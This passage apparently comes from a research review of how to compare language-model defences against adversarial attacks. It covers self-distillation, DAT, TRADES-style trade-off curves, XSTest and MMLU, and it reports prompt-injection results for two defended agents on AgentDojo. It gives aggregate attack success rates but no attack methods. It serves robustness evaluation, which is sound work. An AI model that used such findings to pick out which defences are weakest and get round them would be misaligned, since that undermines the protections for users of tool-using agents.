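Self-distillation beats DAT on both robustness and MMLU, so by those measures there seems to be no reason to use DAT alone. If XSTest replaces MMLU, DAT is a reasonable compromise, and the combined method beats self-distillation on both measures, though its lead on XSTest is only ten prompts and could be chance.

Comparing methods at a single setting each can also mislead, because most defences have a setting that trades robustness against usefulness, such as β in TRADES or the number of training rounds. It is better to train each method at several settings, draw a curve through the results, and compare attack success at the same level of usefulness. Akhondzadeh and colleagues decline to rank self-distillation above training on written refusals because the two had reached different levels of robustness after one round.

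Points on a plot of robustness against helpfulness are also comparable only if they come from the same attack. *SecPO* plots 20 models and defences on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, but takes many of the figures from other papers. Some of those papers used different tasks and attack budgets, so small distances between their points mean little. The defended Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-5.5 faced the same attack on the same 80 pairs of tasks. Qwen completed 90.7% of harmless tasks and the attack succeeded on seven pairs, while GPT-5.5 completed 93.8% and the attack succeeded on nine. Neither model did better on both measures, and a difference of two pairs out of 80 is too small to show which is more secure.
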